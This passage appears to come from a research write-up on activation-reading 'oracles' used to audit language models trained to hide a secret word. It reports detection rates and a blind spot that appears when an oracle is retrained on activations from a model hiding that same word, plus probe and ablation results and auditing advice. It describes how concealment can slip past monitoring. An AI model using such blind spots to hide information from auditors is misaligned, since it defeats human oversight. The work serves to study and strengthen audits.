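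| Oracle's training activations | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The failure was specific to the word. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The oracles differed less on models trained to refuse questions about their word, and these models were harder for every oracle to read.

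A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from a group of middle layers, the probability of the right word rose again. They conclude that the oracle represents the word but fails to turn it into an answer.

The experiment does not establish why training has this effect. One plausible explanation is that the hidden word leaves much the same trace in all of the oracle's training activations, whatever the question. A constant trace does not help predict the answers, so the oracle may learn to ignore it, just as a linear probe learns to ignore a direction that does not vary with the label.

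These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and an artificial task, so other oracles may not have such blind spots. Still, retraining an oracle on a changed model's activations can make it worse at finding what is new, whereas refitting a linear probe on labelled activations from the changed model usually improves the probe. An auditor can keep the original oracle for comparison and plant a known secret in a copy of the changed model to check whether the retrained oracle can report it.
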